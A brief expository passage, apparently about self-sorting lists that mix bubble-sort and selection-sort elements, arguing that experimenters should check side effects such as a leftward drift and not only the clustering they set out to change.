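Whichever method people use, they should measure more than the property they wanted to change. In a list of bubble and selection elements, the clustering might end if both types made equal numbers of moves, but the selection elements would probably still drift left at the start. An experimenter who checked only the clustering would miss any such drift.
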